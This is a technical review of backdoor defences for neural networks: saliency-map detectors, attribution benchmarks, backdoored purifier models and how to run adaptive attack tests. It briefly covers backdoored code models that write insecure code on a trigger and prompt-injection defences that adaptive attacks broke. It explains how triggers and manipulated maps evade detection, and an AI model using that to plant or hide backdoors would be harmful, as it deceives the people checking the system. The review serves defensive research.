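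Bullwinkel and colleagues had the same difficulty in the last step of their scanner. For backdoors that produce a fixed output, they measured how similar a model's answers to different questions became with a candidate trigger. This would not detect backdoors that produce insecure code, so for models with those backdoors they used a program that looks for known vulnerabilities. They flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of vulnerable answers. The scanner can therefore find a trigger when the backdoor's behaviour is unknown, but somebody still has to choose a test that would detect that behaviour.

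The scanner also has to compare rates of vulnerable code over many prompts, because five of the six insecure-code models wrote vulnerable code for 10% to 15% of prompts even without the trigger. A user who wants to check a single request cannot make this comparison.

Running the code may not reveal the backdoor, because the hidden component in Yang and colleagues' experiments does not affect what the circuit does, so the code passes every functional test. Their defence compares token probabilities, so it does not need to judge the finished answer. However, they trained the extractor on 9,600 examples of chip specifications, where engineers can agree on which words affect the circuit. In a request for advice or an essay, the tone and style may be part of what the user wants, so there may be no safe part of the prompt to extract.

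## When maps miss the trigger and attackers adapt

SentiNet, MISA and Februus all rely on a saliency map to locate the trigger. Researchers can test whether the map finds it by planting a backdoor themselves, because they then know which pixels caused the wrong prediction. Several teams have done so without trying to hide the trigger, and the maps still often missed it.

### Grad-CAM on four networks

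Abad and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps from clean and backdoored versions of four networks, using CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 128 × 128 pixels. The trigger was a black square about 10 pixels wide in the top left corner. In the backdoored ResNet and VGG models, the bright area moved clearly to the square. In GoogLeNet it drifted towards the square, and in AlexNet it stayed spread over the whole image. The clean models' maps barely changed when the square was present.

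We can learn little about Grad-CAM from the AlexNet result because the backdoor was weak. Abad and colleagues retrained only some layers of pretrained networks. When they retrained just the last layer of AlexNet, the ASR was almost 0%, and retraining the last three layers rarely raised it much. A map should not highlight a trigger that does not affect the model's output. The results for the other three networks give some support to defences that use Grad-CAM, but they are example images without a score.

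### Seven kinds of map on 36 models

In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) scored saliency maps from 36 ImageNet classifiers in which they had planted backdoors. The classifiers were built on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. Half of them had one target class and a grey square trigger, 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, placed in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other half had eight target classes, each with its own small trigger.

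For each of 100 test images, Lin and colleagues drew a rectangle around the brightest part of the map and calculated two main scores:

IoU = area shared by the rectangle and the trigger / area covered by either

recovery rate = share of images classified correctly once the rectangle's pixels are restored

IoU stands for "intersection over union". The restored pixels come from the same image before the trigger was added, so the recovery rate is roughly what Februus could achieve with a perfect inpainting model.

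The next table averages the published results for five of the seven methods over the six single-target models of each network. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by a more detailed gradient map. Occlusion slides a blank window over the image and records how the output changes. LIME masks many combinations of regions and fits a simple model to estimate how much each region matters.

| Method | VGG-16: IoU / recovery rate | ResNet-50: IoU / recovery rate | AlexNet: IoU / recovery rate |
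|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.26 / 39% | 0.45 / 88% | 0.23 / 52% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.54 / 72% | 0.58 / 88% | 0.41 / 62% |
| Plain gradients | 0.43 / 68% | 0.38 / 67% | 0.59 / 87% |
| Occlusion | 0.35 / 44% | 0.38 / 60% | 0.39 / 71% |
| LIME | 0.44 / 81% | 0.44 / 85% | 0.42 / 79% |

Grad-CAM worked well only on ResNet-50, partly because it marked an area much larger than the trigger. With a 20 × 20 trigger in the corner, its IoU was 0.16 but its recovery rate was 100%. If the marked rectangle contained the whole trigger, it covered about 400 / 0.16 = 2,500 pixels, or 50 × 50. On VGG-16 and AlexNet, Grad-CAM highlighted only a small area inside the trigger, and the rest of the trigger still fooled the model. This may help explain why Februus stopped fewer attacks on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50 in Sun and colleagues' face-recognition tests.

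Plain gradients had a similar problem with large triggers. On VGG-16, their recovery rate for a corner trigger fell from 73% at 20 pixels to 24% at 60, because the map highlighted only the trigger's edges.

LIME was the most consistent method and had the highest recovery rate on 14 of the 18 models with several targets. Lin and colleagues say it can reveal the entire trigger, but its average IoU suggests the match is seldom exact. Some of the results for those 18 models also seem to rest on very few images. For one VGG-16 model, every recovery rate is a multiple of 25%, as would happen if four images were tested.

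Methods that cover parts of the image are also slow, with one taking more than 75 seconds per image on VGG-16. Lin and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are difficult to use for purification because the trigger pixels left behind can still cause the wrong prediction.

### An edge detector as the baseline

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) compared 16 kinds of saliency map with a simple edge detector. The edge detector does not use the model, so a defender learns little about what caused the prediction from a map that performs no better.

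They planted four patch triggers in each of two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19. The triggers were pictures such as a smiley face or a clownfish, 64 pixels wide on an image of 224. For 100 triggered images, they measured the correlation between each map and the trigger's true location:

r = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(mᵢ − m̄) / √(Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σᵢ (mᵢ − m̄)²)

Here aᵢ is the map's value at pixel i, and mᵢ is 1 if the pixel belongs to the trigger and 0 otherwise. Their averages over the image are ā and m̄. A perfect map has a correlation of 1.

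Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Plain gradients, LIME and three other methods did slightly better than the edge detector on average, but others did not, including Integrated Gradients, Guided Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT. MISA's attribution method is based on DeepLIFT.

This score is strict: a map that highlighted exactly a quarter of the patch and nothing else would have a correlation of only 0.48, even though its brightest point would be in the right place. Such a map might be enough for SentiNet's paste test, but probably not for Februus, which has to remove most of the trigger.

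Occlusion did much worse in Lin and colleagues' tests, especially for triggers at random positions. Its window moves in fixed steps, so it can miss part of a trigger that lies between two steps. Casper and colleagues also caution that occlusion has trouble with very small or very large features and with groups of features. The best method in one benchmark may therefore not be the best for an unknown trigger.

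Casper and colleagues then tested nine methods that generate suspected triggers from the model itself, so they need no triggered images. For each method, 100 people looked at the generated images and tried to pick the real trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and people were right no more than 50% of the time with any method. None of the methods was generally successful when the trigger was a visual style applied to the whole picture.

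### A later benchmark with faint triggers

A later benchmark gives a more favourable picture of detailed maps. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), a different team from SampDetox's, tested nine attribution methods on backdoored ResNet-18 models in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. The triggers included a semi-transparent watermark and invisible input-specific patterns.

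They replaced the pixels that each map ranked highest with the same pixels from the clean image, and measured how far the ASR fell. They also measured trigger recall:

recall = trigger pixels among the top k% of the map / all trigger pixels

If a trigger covers 100 pixels and the map's top pixels include 60 of them, recall is 0.6. Methods that score individual pixels generally did better than Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, was one of the best at locating the watermark. Guided Grad-CAM again did much better than Grad-CAM alone.

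More visible triggers were not easier to locate. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model can learn a clear trigger without changing its weights much, so the trigger does not attract more attention. A defender therefore can't assume that a bold sticker will show up brightly on the saliency map.

The results also depended on how the maps were computed. Plain gradients worked better with the sign of each value ignored, while Grad-CAM worked better when applied to the model's probabilities instead of its raw scores. This might explain part of the disagreement with Casper and colleagues, whose maps could have both positive and negative values. If a trigger's pixels have mixed signs, their values partly cancel out in the correlation even when all the pixels matter.

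Yang and colleagues left ImageNet out of their tests of input-specific triggers because replacing random pixels was enough to stop the attack. When a trigger is that fragile, a low ASR after a repair doesn't show that the saliency map located the trigger. Comparing the result with repairs based on random maps would show whether the low ASR depended on the saliency map.

### When nobody knows what to look for

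All these tests scored maps against a known trigger. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether maps help someone who does not know what to look for. They studied spurious signals, features that happen to occur with one class in the training data but have no real connection to it.

They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In each case they added a signal (a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. When they added the same signal to an image from another class, the model predicted the signal's class more than 85% of the time. ASR measures the same thing, so the signal worked much like a trigger.

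Adebayo and colleagues used structural similarity (SSIM) to compare four kinds of map from these models with maps from normal models. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and above 0.75 as high. The next table gives the lowest and highest scores among the four kinds of map when the signal was a tag. The "ideal map" highlights only the tag.

| Maps compared | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
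|---|---|---|---|
| Model that relies on the tag, with the ideal map | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Normal model, with the ideal map | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| The two models, on images without the tag | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

The maps usually highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also highlighted it when the model did not. On the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the ideal map slightly better for the normal model (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71). A detector that used only the highlighted area would therefore raise false alarms. SentiNet's paste test should prevent many of these, because pasting the tag onto other images would not change a normal model's predictions.

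On images without the tag, the maps from the two models were only weakly similar for three of the four methods. That difference may be useful evidence, but finding it this way requires a normal model for comparison, which a defender rarely has. None of the methods worked reliably with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use. The defective model got a median rating of 3 from people who saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not they knew about possible spurious signals, and a median of 4 from people who saw only the model's predictions. The maps made people a little more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model.

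*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) found that explanations often contain information about an unknown spurious signal, but in a form that people can't easily see. This supports giving maps to a second classifier instead of a person, though the classifier still needs suitable examples to learn from.

### Must a hidden trigger be a weak one?

Defenders often argue that an attacker cannot hide a trigger from the map without weakening the attack. The argument depends on three claims:

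1. The map is brighter wherever the image has more influence on the prediction.
2. A trigger needs a lot of influence in one place to override the object in the picture.
3. The attacker cannot change how the model's maps respond to that influence.

If all three are true, making the trigger dimmer on the map means reducing its influence, and the ASR should fall.

The tests with planted triggers weaken the first claim, since maps missed influential triggers that nobody had tried to hide. The claim that a trigger's influence is concentrated in one place is reasonable for a small patch, but a blended trigger can have the same total influence without creating a bright spot on the map. If a trigger adds 10 to the target class's score, that averages 0.1 per pixel over a 10 × 10 patch but only about 0.0002 per pixel over a 224 × 224 image.

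The third claim is weakest when the attacker supplies the model. Chou and colleagues' main evidence came from sticker attacks on a clean network that the attacker could not change. An attacker who poisons the training data or controls training also shapes the network that produces the saliency map.

*Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* and the studies reviewed in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* show that whoever trains a model can alter its saliency maps without changing its accuracy on clean images, so an ordinary accuracy test will not reveal the change. Doan and colleagues tried to mislead Februus through training and failed, but they tested only a few methods.

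A normal-looking map is therefore weak evidence that an input or a model is safe, or that a repair has worked. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy show Grad-CAM maps highlighting the traffic sign again after TRIM has removed a trigger, and treat this as confirmation that the defence works. The maps are consistent with a successful repair, but they are only a few examples, and Grad-CAM can miss a trigger that still has some effect. The ASR on repaired images is better evidence.

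### Countermeasures for altered maps

*Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* also proposes a defence that needs no retraining. It changes the network's batch normalisation layers, which keep the values in each channel on a similar scale. A channel is one of the feature maps in a layer. These layers normally use an average and a spread stored during training, followed by a learned scale and shift. The defence calculates new values from the images in the current batch and leaves out the learned scale and shift:

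x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

Here x is a value in one channel, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that channel over the current batch, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For example, if a channel has a mean of 4 and a variance of 4, a value of 10 becomes about 3.

The reasoning is that manipulating a model partly affects its learned scale and shift. The researchers compared attacked models with the originals and found changes in these values as well as in the other weights.

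The defence worked well with Grad-CAM. For attacks that changed the prediction but kept the map looking normal, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 0% on both CIFAR-10 and German road signs. The models then correctly classified 83% to 87% of triggered CIFAR-10 images and 95% of triggered road signs. But when the attack was aimed at plain gradient maps, the ASR on road signs was still 57%, and accuracy on triggered signs was only 25%.

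The method applies only to networks with batch normalisation. Models without these layers were just as easy to attack, and the paper leaves their defence to future work. Vision transformers usually use a different kind of normalisation, which the tests did not cover. The defence also works best with more than five images in a batch, although the attack success rate was already low with one. In larger batches, an image's prediction can depend on the other images in the batch, which is inconvenient for a car that has to act on each frame.

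The tests did not include a successful attack designed to evade the new normalisation. The paper argues that evading it would probably lower the model's accuracy on clean images and expose the attacker. That is plausible, but defenders have made similar arguments about hidden triggers before, and such arguments need testing.

One earlier countermeasure is to train the network with a smoother activation function, so that small changes to an image have less effect on its saliency map. This did not stop the attacks in the same paper's tests. For Grad-CAM and one related method, the median rank correlation between the attacked and original maps stayed below 0.3, where 1 would mean identical pixel rankings.

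*Robust Attribution Regularization* adds a penalty during training to make maps more stable, but this does not carry over to every type of map. Both approaches also require an honest trainer, so they can protect a company that trains its own model from someone who later manipulates the inputs, but they offer no assurance about a model an attacker trained.

Combining several kinds of saliency map makes it harder for an attacker to mislead all of them at once, and a defender can do this with a model that is already trained. Combining maps helps less if they all share a weakness, such as relying on gradients, and a poor method might add its own errors.

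A more direct check is to cover part of the image and see whether the prediction changes. If the map highlights the middle of a stop sign but covering the bottom corner changes the label, the map has missed a region that affects the prediction. BackdoorIDS and TRIM both avoid gradient maps in this way, but they make other assumptions about the trigger.

### Which assumption each trigger breaks

The next table matches types of trigger to the assumptions they break.

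| Trigger | Assumption that fails | Consequence for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Several patches that each work alone | The trigger is in one place | Removing one patch leaves the prediction unchanged |
| Faint pattern across the image | The trigger is in one place | There is no separate region to cut out or repaint |
| Input-specific pattern | The trigger has the same form on every input | Pasting it onto other images has little effect |
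| Trigger for one source class | The trigger works on every input | Most images in a paste test keep their labels |
| Ordinary object or broad stripes | Regeneration removes the trigger | The generative model may redraw it |

Nguyen and Tran's input-specific triggers, which are often fragmented, can break the assumptions that a trigger has one location and a fixed form. They defeated SentiNet and were also the hardest for TRIM. VIF and AIF still stopped most of these attacks because they redraw the whole image and don't rely on either assumption.

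Networks also seem to process different types of trigger differently. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) used known triggers to find the direction that represents a trigger in the model's internal values. Changing the values along this direction strengthened or weakened the backdoor. Following the direction through the layers, they found that fixed patches behaved differently from faint triggers spread across the image. They propose a detector for faint triggers that examines only the model's weights, without any data. A defender would need another method for patches.

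*GARD* (2026), a defence for models that learn from paired images and text, shows how a search can miss a backdoor if it tests the wrong kind of area. It adjusts an artificial pattern on an image and measures which classes become more likely. For BadVision, which uses a blended trigger, the target class ranked first when the pattern covered the whole image but 218th when the pattern was limited to one small area.

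The exact size and position mattered much less. The BadCLIP trigger is a 16 × 16 patch in the bottom right corner, but a 32 × 32 pattern in the centre still raised the target class the most out of 1,000 classes. *GARD* therefore uses both a whole-image pattern and a local one, without trying to reproduce the trigger.

Combining detectors can cover more trigger types but also adds false alarms. If two detectors each wrongly flag 5% of clean images, and their errors are independent, together they flag 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. Adding a third such detector raises this to 14.3%. The gain in detection may be small if the detectors rely on the same assumption, as SentiNet and MISA do: they use different maps, but both depend on a paste test.

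### Downloaded purifiers

Purification adds another model that the defender has to trust. ZIP and SampDetox each use a pretrained diffusion model, and TRIM can use three pretrained networks. A defender who downloads these models takes on the same risk as someone who downloads a classifier.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watch the Watcher!* that a diffusion model used to protect a classifier can itself have a backdoor. The backdoored model works normally on ordinary inputs but gives much less protection when an input carries the attacker's trigger. They tested defences against adversarial changes to images, but backdoor defences use diffusion models in much the same way.

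A defender's usual tests would probably miss a compromised purifier. They would measure clean accuracy and the ASR of some known triggers, and the purifier could do well on both. It could even add a vulnerability to a system whose classifier was clean.

Comparing the classifier's predictions before and after purification offers some protection. If a purifier turns a correctly classified stop sign into an image that the classifier labels "speed limit", the system can flag the input because the predictions differ. But if the same attacker supplied both models, the prediction could be "speed limit" before and after, and the comparison would miss the attack. Using a purifier and a classifier from unrelated sources is therefore safer. A second purifier from another source would also help, though it would require more computation.

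A file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, can confirm that nobody changed the file after publication, but not that the publisher was honest or the training data was clean.

Defenders who train a purifier in-house don't have to download one, but training is expensive and their training images may still be poisoned. Good results can depend on a specialised model, as they did for SampDetox on faces, so defenders have a reason to download one even from a less well-known publisher. For small patches on small pictures, TRIM's OpenCV function is an alternative with no trained weights to poison.

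### What a convincing adaptive test requires

Many defence papers test an attacker who knows about the defence, but the attack is often too weak to show much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined 13 published defences whose inventors had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. They got past all 13, but had to tailor their approach to each one. Tramèr had also worked on SentiNet.

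The same problem has since appeared with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompts that make a model break its rules or follow an attacker's instructions. Most of the defences had an originally reported ASR close to zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Neither study is about backdoors, but both show that a failed attack is weak evidence for a defence if its designers did not try very hard to break it.

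A test of a backdoor defence should give the attacker every capability the threat model allows. If the defence is meant for outsourced models, the test should let the attacker train the model with the defence in mind. Februus's tests came closer to this standard than SentiNet's did.

The attack should also target the system's final decision. MISA flags an image only if both of its stages do, so showing that one stage is hard to fool does not show that the whole system is. For a defence with random steps, such as SampDetox, the attacker should be able to prepare for the range of possible results, and the test should repeat each attack several times.

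Researchers also need to confirm that the attack works when the defence is off. The backdoors that barely worked in AlexNet, and the invisible triggers that random pixel changes could disable, would make almost any defence look successful. Testing with an attack that fails without the defence doesn't measure how secure the defence is. If the attack fails only when the defence is on, the researchers should try to find out why and adjust the attack.

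When ZIP was tested against an attacker who had prepared for it, running the defence helped the attacker. Shi and colleagues responded by changing the transformation. A complete test would let the attacker prepare for that change too, and let both sides keep adapting until further changes made little difference.

Evaluators should fix the defender's settings before the test, using only data a real defender would have. Breaking this rule makes a defence look better than it would against an unknown trigger, and both Sun and colleagues' tests of Februus and the original tests of SampDetox broke it. Evaluators should also report the ASR, clean accuracy and false positive rate at the same settings, since a defence can easily improve one by making another worse.

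The worst result matters more than the average. If a defence leaves an attack success rate of 1% for four attacks and 60% for a fifth, the average is 12.8%, but an attacker who knows about the defence will choose the fifth. Adding more easy attacks to the test would lower the average without improving the defence.

Small tests can also miss a useful attack. If none of 100 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 46% chance of at least one success. Even a larger test covers only the attacks that the researchers thought of, so they should publish the code and the backdoored models for other teams to attack.
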